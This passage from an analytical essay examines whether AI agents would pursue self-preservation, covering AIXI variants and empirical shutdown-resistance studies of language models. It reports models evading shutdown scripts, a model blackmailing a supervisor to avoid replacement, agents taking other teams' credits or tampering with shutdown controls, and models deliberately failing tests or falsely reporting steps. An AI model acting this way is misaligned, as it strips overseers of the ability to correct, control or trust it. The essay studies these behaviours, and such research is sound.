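| Thinks everything is physical | Guards server A | Guards server B, if it wrongly thinks it runs there |
| Thinks it has a non-physical mind | Guards server A, as the only means by which its mind can act | Guards neither, if it expects its mind to go on moving parcels unaided |

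The pursuit claim requires a machine to have a causal belief, that its influence will end if a particular object stops working. It could learn this as people do, from minor damage and from seeing what happens to others like it, without forming a view about what minds are. A convinced dualist machine could therefore protect the right server, and being a convinced physicalist would not guarantee that a machine did so.

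### Versions of AIXI that include themselves

Researchers have long tried to give AIXI a self-model. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, for example, studies agents whose code is part of an environment that can read and overwrite it. An obvious approach is to have AIXI predict its own actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and show that, even in an environment that just returns whatever the agent sends, there are some sequences of actions for which it never reliably learns to expect this. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence, but they prove that changing how it handles the missing probability lets it learn any deterministic environment.

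AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. One remedy is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. When a definite answer would create a paradox, the oracle answers at random. An agent with access to this oracle can include accurate descriptions of itself among its hypotheses.

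Wyeth uses this device to define self-reflective AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead of assuming that it will choose them well. This agent can learn that radiation corrupts its behaviour and stay out of the dangerous rooms, but it may not trust itself. In Wyeth's example, an agent that swims well wants to reach another island but won't jump in, because it isn't sure that it will choose to swim once it is in the water. A theorem was supposed to show that an agent with enough confidence in itself does nearly as well as possible, but Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken. According to Wyeth, self-reflective AIXI can also learn that it is not embedded in the world, if that is true, instead of assuming it from the start.

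*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to many agents. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two copies of such an agent can cooperate in this game because each expects the other to make the same choice.

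Meulemans and colleagues study cooperation, but the same reasoning would affect resistance to shutdown. Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of a machine, has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each act of resistance, and scraps all the copies if it notices even one. A machine that considers only its own action calculates a 10 per cent risk of being scrapped if it resists. One that expects all the copies to act alike, with each act noticed or missed independently, calculates a risk of more than 99.99 per cent, and so has a strong reason to comply. If resistance could succeed only when many copies joined in, expecting them to act alike would instead make resistance more attractive.

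A stronger claim about power comes from Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. An agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry about what happens next:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(a;\, s').$$

Here *a* is what the agent does, *s′* is the state that results, and *I* measures how much we learn about one from knowing the other. In the earlier example, an agent at the hub can choose among three rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while an agent in the shutdown state has zero empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that a variant called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through every plan, comes to maximise an estimate of empowerment. They conclude that universal agents would seek power out of curiosity as well as for reward.

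The mathematics doesn't seem to show that the agent will seek empowerment. The estimate of empowerment equals the true value minus a gap, which measures how far the agent's prediction of its own behaviour is from the best policy. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero. This makes the estimate accurate, but it doesn't lead the agent to states where empowerment is high. If the shutdown state carries the highest reward, the agent will learn to go there, and the gap will still close. The argument also relies on a term, absent from the original Self-AIXI, that rewards closing the gap.

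Curiosity could work against survival, since the agent in the anvil example drops the anvil on its own head out of curiosity. An agent that values many distinguishable futures for their own sake would avoid shutdown, but because keeping its options open is then one of its final goals, its behaviour is not evidence that agents with almost any final goal would do the same.

### Agents that suspect a simulation

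The warehouse machine can illustrate the case that Bostrom raised, of an agent that suspects it is in a computer simulation. Suppose the machine wants to ship real parcels. Leaving the technician's appointment alone gets 8,000 of them out, and moving it gets 9,000 on average. But the machine gives probability *s* to the idea that the calendar is part of a simulated test. If it passes by leaving the appointment alone, the company will put it to work and it will ship 8,000 real parcels. If it fails, the company will scrap it. Moving the appointment is then better only if

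$$(1-s) \times 9{,}000 > 8{,}000,$$

that is, if *s* is below one in nine. A more suspicious machine complies, but it does so to secure its future in the warehouse. Its belief has changed the means and left the instrumental goal in place.

Other beliefs about being in a simulation would also remove or weaken the goal. If the machine were sure that the simulation would end tonight whatever it did, it would have no use for tomorrow's electricity. If it thought the simulators would keep it running only while it was interesting to watch, being interesting would matter more to it than the processors it could see. None of these beliefs conflicts with physicalism, since the simulators' computer could itself be physical.

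### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent may also discover that its goal refers to something its new theory of the world leaves out. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that must keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be clear which states satisfy its goal. Until the machine translates the goal into the new theory, it can't plan to achieve it, and no resource is useful as a means to it.

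De Blanc tested a method of translating an agent's goal from one model of the world to another on a small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five places. A program looks for the correspondence between the two models that best preserves what each action does and what the agent sees in each place. In the best of ten runs, each end of the old corridor matched the same end of the new one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The middle place of the five matched each of the two inner places of the old model with a probability of about a half. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, it would now have given the middle place about half the value it had given its original goal.

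AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to the rewards it receives, and these don't change when its theory does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build a machine care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the machine may try to manipulate.

For the convergence argument, the important question is which goals an agent can keep when its picture of the world changes. Bostrom mentions that an agent might rewrite its goal to fit the new picture, which is a way of keeping the goal. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the things people value, such as friends and houses, belong to a high-level description that stays usable when the underlying physical theory changes. Goals about digits of pi or cups of coffee should survive for the same reason.

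A machine's own metaphysics could matter directly in one kind of case, where its final goal depends on something it stops believing in. Suppose its goal is to bring peace to the souls of the dead, and it becomes convinced that everything is physical and souls don't exist. It would then lose its reason to stay switched on, unless it found a physical equivalent of the goal, such as honouring the wishes people expressed while they were alive.

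## Language models facing shutdown and whether their goals are real

Unlike AIXI, which nobody can build, a language model can be tested by giving it a task, telling it that somebody is about to switch it off, and watching what it does. Several groups have run such tests since 2025. Their results bear directly on the pursuit claim, though it is often hard to tell what, if anything, the models were pursuing.

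### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

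This doesn't surprise him, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the user gave them a clearer instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent once the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

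Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the test at Google DeepMind to find out why models behave like this, and reported the results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next maths problem after being told that this would shut it down.

| Condition | Gemini complied |
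|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| The user says that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The user adds that this outranks every other instruction, and explains how to comply | 100% |
| The user also says that the shutdown will wipe this model and that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown message comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

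OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions.

Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Among the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, this possibility appeared in 33 per cent of those without a warning and 89 per cent of the smaller number with one. One of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room. A player who finds the key and hears an announcement that taking it will end the game early may well assume that the announcement is part of the game.

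Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted shutdown in this test because the instructions were unclear. They say models may still have a mild preference for staying on that the test is too noisy to detect. A member of the Palisade team has since agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general wish to survive.

However, the convergence argument needs only a drive to complete tasks. Geoffrey Hinton's version, for example, never assumed that a machine would value survival for its own sake. Readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued about this point. One reader thought the models had noticed that avoiding shutdown would help, but had given more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers answered that the results showed at most "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it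 would interrupt its current task, and were not evidence of a "general" tendency to self-preservation that training had built in.

The critic replied that the narrow kind is dangerous enough. If every new copy of a model concludes that staying on would help with its current task, people face much the same risk as they would from a machine with one lasting goal. The two also disagreed about control. The researcher thought that if a sentence in the instructions reliably overrides the task, developers can set limits in ordinary language. The critic expected each such instruction to stop one unwanted behaviour and miss the next.

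### A model facing replacement

In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, a Claude model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In another version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better performer with the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. A planner that cared only about those priorities should have favored the replacement, just as the pi machine would favor a successor that computed more digits. Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the description of the replacement, and some asserted that self-preservation was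 critical. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

The models may also have been acting out a story. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SurvAIval* that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is weak evidence against role-play, because a model that is fully in character will also write that the situation is real, and a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well.

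In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models from mid-2025 or earlier. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They judged that none of the studies gave strong grounds for predicting what models would do outside an experiment.

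### Whether training for results makes it worse

Yufei He and colleagues asked in 2025 whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They suspected it does, because a system that learns from results may learn to do whatever produces them. In an example they described, a model that was supposed to make money started copying itself.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests a single model, OLMo-3, on the same 76 tasks at successive stages of its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement on problems whose answers a program can check. After the comparisons, it had started to behave instrumentally on ten more tasks than it had stopped on. By the end of reinforcement learning, it had stopped on ten more than it had started on. So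 reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen the tendency. But results from one model can't show what usually happens, and rewards for correct answers to short problems may give little practice in staying switched on.

### When breaking a rule is useful

Newer tests change one feature of a situation at a time, which gives better evidence about causes. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven kinds of routine computer work, each with an official route and a shortcut. For example, to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran out, a model could request an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the shortcut was to tamper with shutdown controls.

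The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rate changed when the researchers altered a single condition.

| Change | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The official route no longer works | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The task is critical | 0.0 |
| The agent's own existence is also at stake | −0.5 |
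| A permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | −7.6 |

The models broke rules more often when they had no other way to finish, and they used a permitted shortcut less often when it was useless. Dramatic language made almost no difference. These results are roughly what we would expect from a system that chooses means to an end. But two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In one job with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

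Zhang and colleagues tested decisions that directly affect the agent. In one of their 142 scenarios, an agent that works in a hospital pharmacy has to report a fault in its own dose checks, even though this will get it deactivated or restricted. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome 26.4 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition of these attempts is broad enough to include handing the decision back to the person who delegated it, which accounts for 43 per cent of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases and may sometimes be sensible.

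Here the agent's own fate did affect its behaviour. Agents prevented the outcome in 24 per cent of runs when they faced permanent deletion and in 12 per cent when they faced only restrictions. The results may differ from those of *Instrumental Choices* because tampering with a budget to finish a job is a different kind of decision from failing to report your own fault.

Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that differ only in who or what would be harmed. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers in a knowledge test in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. But agents told to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in only 10 per cent of runs, compared with 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another pair, agents resisted a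 cost cut more often when it would remove an ordinary tool than when it would remove the agent itself. Much of the apparent self-preservation therefore seems to protect something else.

The agents' statements were a poor guide to their actions. In 35 per cent of the cases of self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step but never did. Similar questions now arise outside tests. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described agents that went further than anyone intended, perhaps through harmless over-persistence, and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

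### A goal, a role or an unclear instruction

A model that avoids shutdown may have staying on as a final goal, or it may need to stay on to finish a task. It may be continuing a story in which threatened machines fight back, as they do in much of the fiction that language models are trained on. Or it may be unable to determine which of two instructions takes priority. These explanations predict different responses to changes in the test.

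| Change to the test | Survival as a final goal | Survival as a means to the task | Acting a part | Unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Resists if the story suggests it | Complies |
| A successor will finish the task just as well | Resists | Complies | Resists if the story suggests it | May resist, if it thinks it has to finish the task itself |
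| The user puts shutdown first | Resists, unless obedience matters more to it | Resists, unless obedience matters more to it | Follows the new script | Complies |
| The same choice appears in dull office language | Resists | Resists | Mostly complies | No change |

Gemini always complied with shutdown after it had submitted its answers, which is evidence against a strong final goal of survival, at least in that test. When a model uses blackmail to avoid being replaced by a successor that shares its priorities, its behaviour fits survival as a final goal, or role-play, better than survival as a means to completing a task, unless the model distrusted the successor. The shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* are hard to explain as role-play, because transferring cloud credits gives a model little story to act out.

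A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't settle whether its goals are real either. In *SurvAIval*, two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers had saved called nearly every scenario a test, but still tried to preserve themselves. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) isolates self-interest by changing a model's role while keeping the evidence the same. The model sees performance figures for two systems and has to recommend one. In one version it is the system already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. A model that judged only by the figures would recommend the same system both times. If it instead recommends whichever system it is, its role has changed its verdict.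 However, a model that was only acting the part would do the same, particularly if the test asks the candidate to argue for its own installation.

An agent that is only playing a part can still take the credits or send the threatening email, but the reason it does so affects what will happen next. A developer could clarify the instructions if they were unclear, or give the model a different role if it was playing one. Neither fix would reliably change a goal that the model brought to every situation.

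### What it would take for a goal to be real

In the table, "having a goal" is one explanation among several. A goal realist would agree and add that a model has its goal whether or not anyone has noticed it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that having goals is nothing more than being predictable from what he called the intentional stance. We take this stance when we treat a system as a rational agent and predict what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have, as when we expect a chess engine to save its queen. He considered such goals real, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes him as saying that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if the stance predicts its behaviour well.

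A critic may object that AI systems are really just mechanisms, even if it is useful to talk about them as agents. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) answers that on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of talking this way is at least good evidence that the systems are agents. This will satisfy only people who already accept the criterion. A realist can point out that it is also useful to say that water seeks its own level, although water is not an agent.

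Okasha's worry that talk of goals may be only a projection counts against both views. Saying that a model is trying to do something would then be like calling the sea angry, and wouldn't be true or false in the way a statement about voltages is. A projectivist who watches Grok 4 bypass the shutdown script can describe everything it did but would deny that there is a further fact about what it wanted.

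Even if there is a fact about what a language model wants, we may be unable to find it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that we can work out what a dog believes because we already know roughly what dogs want. With a language model, we know neither its beliefs nor its desires. Gemini might have renamed the shutdown script because it wanted to keep running and believed the threat was real, or because it wanted to solve puzzles and believed the script was one. Both explanations predict the same action, so to tell which is right we would have to change the situation until they predict different ones.

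### Whether counting goals assumes that goals are real

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, bring goal realism into the debate about how likely dangerous goals are. They dispute the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. According to that argument, a schemer could have almost any final goal and still do well in training, because it would behave well in order to pass. An honest system needs fairly specific goals, so there are more ways to be a schemer.

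Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the argument. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The functions that get those 992 right and nearly everything else wrong vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly. By the same reasoning, the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to add. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide the possibilities, as happened when we split the shutdown state in the power-seeking theorem.

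One could try to rescue the argument by applying indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If a network had a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursued whatever was in the slot, goals would explain behaviour, so it might be legitimate to count goals but not behaviours, which would block the parody. Belrose and Pope call this picture of a network goal realism and reject it. They instead hold a view they call goal reductionism, in which a network learns many habits that different contexts set off, and people may then sum up those habits by saying that the network has a goal.

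They don't claim that every counting argument needs this picture. Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a second argument, for readers who still accepted some form of indifference. "Goal realism" as they define it is also stronger than the view that goals are facts. Someone could hold that a model really has a goal, made up of many habits that work together, and still deny that it has a goal slot.

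Even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any general way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans with a language model, scores them with a program trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If the number of plans grows, they expect the planner to find plans that exploit flaws in the scoring program, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than to start blackmailing the hospital's administrators into cancelling all surgery. This is plausible for that design, because the scoring program doesn't model the hospital's future and has learned only what risky plans in its training data looked like. A planner that predicted the consequences of its plans could behave quite differently. One critic also argued that training might produce general-purpose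 search for the same reason that networks generalise at all, which is that one general method can replace many separate tricks.

When a language model takes its tasks from users, the prompt functions partly as a goal slot. If you ask the same model to book a flight and then to cancel it, its behaviour changes to match. The model is therefore retargetable to some extent, whatever it contains internally. We can also observe what tasks people give it, so we don't need to guess them using the principle of indifference.

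### Counting goals and counting plans

Turner, whose theorems are the best-known attempt to count goals, argued in January 2026 that convergence always depends on the AI's "psychology", by which he means anything that affects how it computes its next action. He was responding to people who argue that most plans for accomplishing a given difficult task, such as a major scientific advance, are dangerous whatever sort of AI carries them out.

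Turner calls this success-conditioned convergence because it assumes success and concerns what most successful plans involve. He distinguishes it from instrumental convergence, which varies the goal and concerns which actions most goals favour. He thinks both need a further assumption about how the AI selects plans. For example, suppose a hallway has apples at one end and bananas at the other, each behind a one-way door. The layout prevents a person in the hallway from having both, but it doesn't determine which door they will choose.

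In the coffee robot's kitchen, for example, leaving the door open lowers the chance of success by about 8.6 percentage points. Turner calls this kind of reduction the alignment tax. Its size depends on the kitchen and the people in it, but whether the robot accepts it depends on the robot. One that always picks the plan with the best chance of success locks the door, while one that refuses to shut people out leaves it open. The danger would lie wholly in the task only if no acceptable plan could succeed.

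A reader replied that a count of plans may still be a good first explanation. If you close a sliding door between two containers of gas, you will almost certainly not trap nearly all the gas on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles put it there. With just 100 particles, the chance of finding at least 90 on the left is less than one in ten million billion. A device that tracked each particle and moved the door at the right moments could trap the gas on one side, but without one, you can predict the result from the count. Similarly, if most ways of accomplishing a hard task would harm people, that might be the main reason a particular AI does harm.

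The reader claimed only that Turner hadn't ruled out AI being like the gas. The analogy works best if a plan's harmfulness has no effect on whether it is selected. Training is supposed to make harmfulness matter, though perhaps not reliably. In *Instrumental Choices*, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had the same plans available when the official route was blocked but chose differently, so a count of the plans couldn't have predicted the difference.

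Another reader observed that Turner's "psychology" is in practice a probability for each way of behaving, so it needn't refer to anything inside the machine. A rule that always stops unsafe actions would be part of this psychology. If this is right, Turner's argument requires assumptions about how an AI will behave, but not goal realism.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* actions, the measure is

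$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(a)\big] - \log\tfrac{1}{n}.$$

Here *a* is the action the system takes, and $\pi_\beta(a)$ is the probability that an agent with the supposed goal would take it. The number β sets how reliably that agent acts on the goal, and we choose the value that gives the best predictions. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its score for the goal of getting cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moved at random would score zero.

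We can roughly apply the same idea to Gemini's maths test. Gemini failed to comply in 93 per cent of runs without a warning and in none of the runs with the clearest instructions. If we weight the two conditions equally and assume that Gemini places a fixed value on staying on, we have to predict the same failure rate for both. The best such prediction is 46.5 per cent, which scores about 0.002. If we let its goal depend on the instructions, we can match both rates and score about 0.57. MacDermott and colleagues make the same general point, that the measure has to include the prompt when an agent takes its goal from one.

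They also prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. This helps explain why survival as a means is so hard to distinguish from survival as an end. If the coffee robot can help get the coffee only by keeping itself running, its behaviour will suggest that it cares about running at least as much as about coffee. To tell the difference, we have to stop the coffee from depending on the robot's survival, for instance by having a second robot ready to bring it.

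The measure has two weaknesses. Every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so we have to choose in advance which outcomes to consider. A high score in familiar situations also may not carry over to new ones. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether behaviour is close to optimal for many goals that each reward only a few states.

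Both approaches risk confusing a lack of motivation with a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

$$\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of abilities} - \text{random score}}.$$

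The researchers asked models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm and full effort would give 18 cm, a model that builds one of 17.1 cm has a goal-directedness of 0.7. To estimate what full effort would achieve, the researchers tested each skill separately. Models measured a block several times when measuring was the whole task, but fewer times when it was the first step in building a tower. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Every goal came from the prompt, and the tests, run in March and April 2025, included several models from 2024.

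In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. So the model could pursue a means to its goal, but it sometimes also pursued something that only looked like a means.

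They then trained simple programs to read the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions broadly agreed with the map. Evidence of this kind can help determine whether an agent that takes a wrong turn is indifferent to the goal or mistaken about where it is.

### Stable dispositions without real goals

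If projectivists are right that there are no facts about what models want, we can still restate the pursuit claim in terms of dispositions. Across a wide range of tasks, capable systems would tend to keep themselves running and gather resources when doing so helped with the task. The team's loss of 500 credits to GLM-5.1 doesn't depend on whether the model really wanted anything.

The restated claim is still stronger than the claim that models sometimes avoid shutdown. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a language agent in a simulation whose initial description included a plan to hold a Valentine's Day party. The agent had many conversations during the day, which had little in common except that they helped bring the party about. On a dispositional account, an agent desires something if it tends to act in ways that help bring it about across many situations. The pursuit claim likewise requires a model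 to tend to avoid shutdown, by whatever means are available, when staying on would help, and to lose that tendency when it would not.

Current models meet this standard only in part. They used a permitted shortcut less often when it stopped being useful, and Gemini stopped avoiding shutdown once it had submitted its answers. But GPT-OSS-20B tried to get a key that opened nothing, some agents defended ordinary tools as readily as themselves, and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't use any of the shortcuts. The evidence supports a tendency in some capable models under some conditions, which is weaker than the pursuit claim.

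Goal realism could support predictions about situations that researchers can't test. No experiment has put a model in a position to take power from people. If researchers found an inner goal that stayed the same across every situation they could test, and that the model's plans consistently served, they would have reason to expect it to shape the model's behaviour in that position too. If they found only habits triggered by particular contexts, they would have to ask which of those contexts the new situation most resembled.
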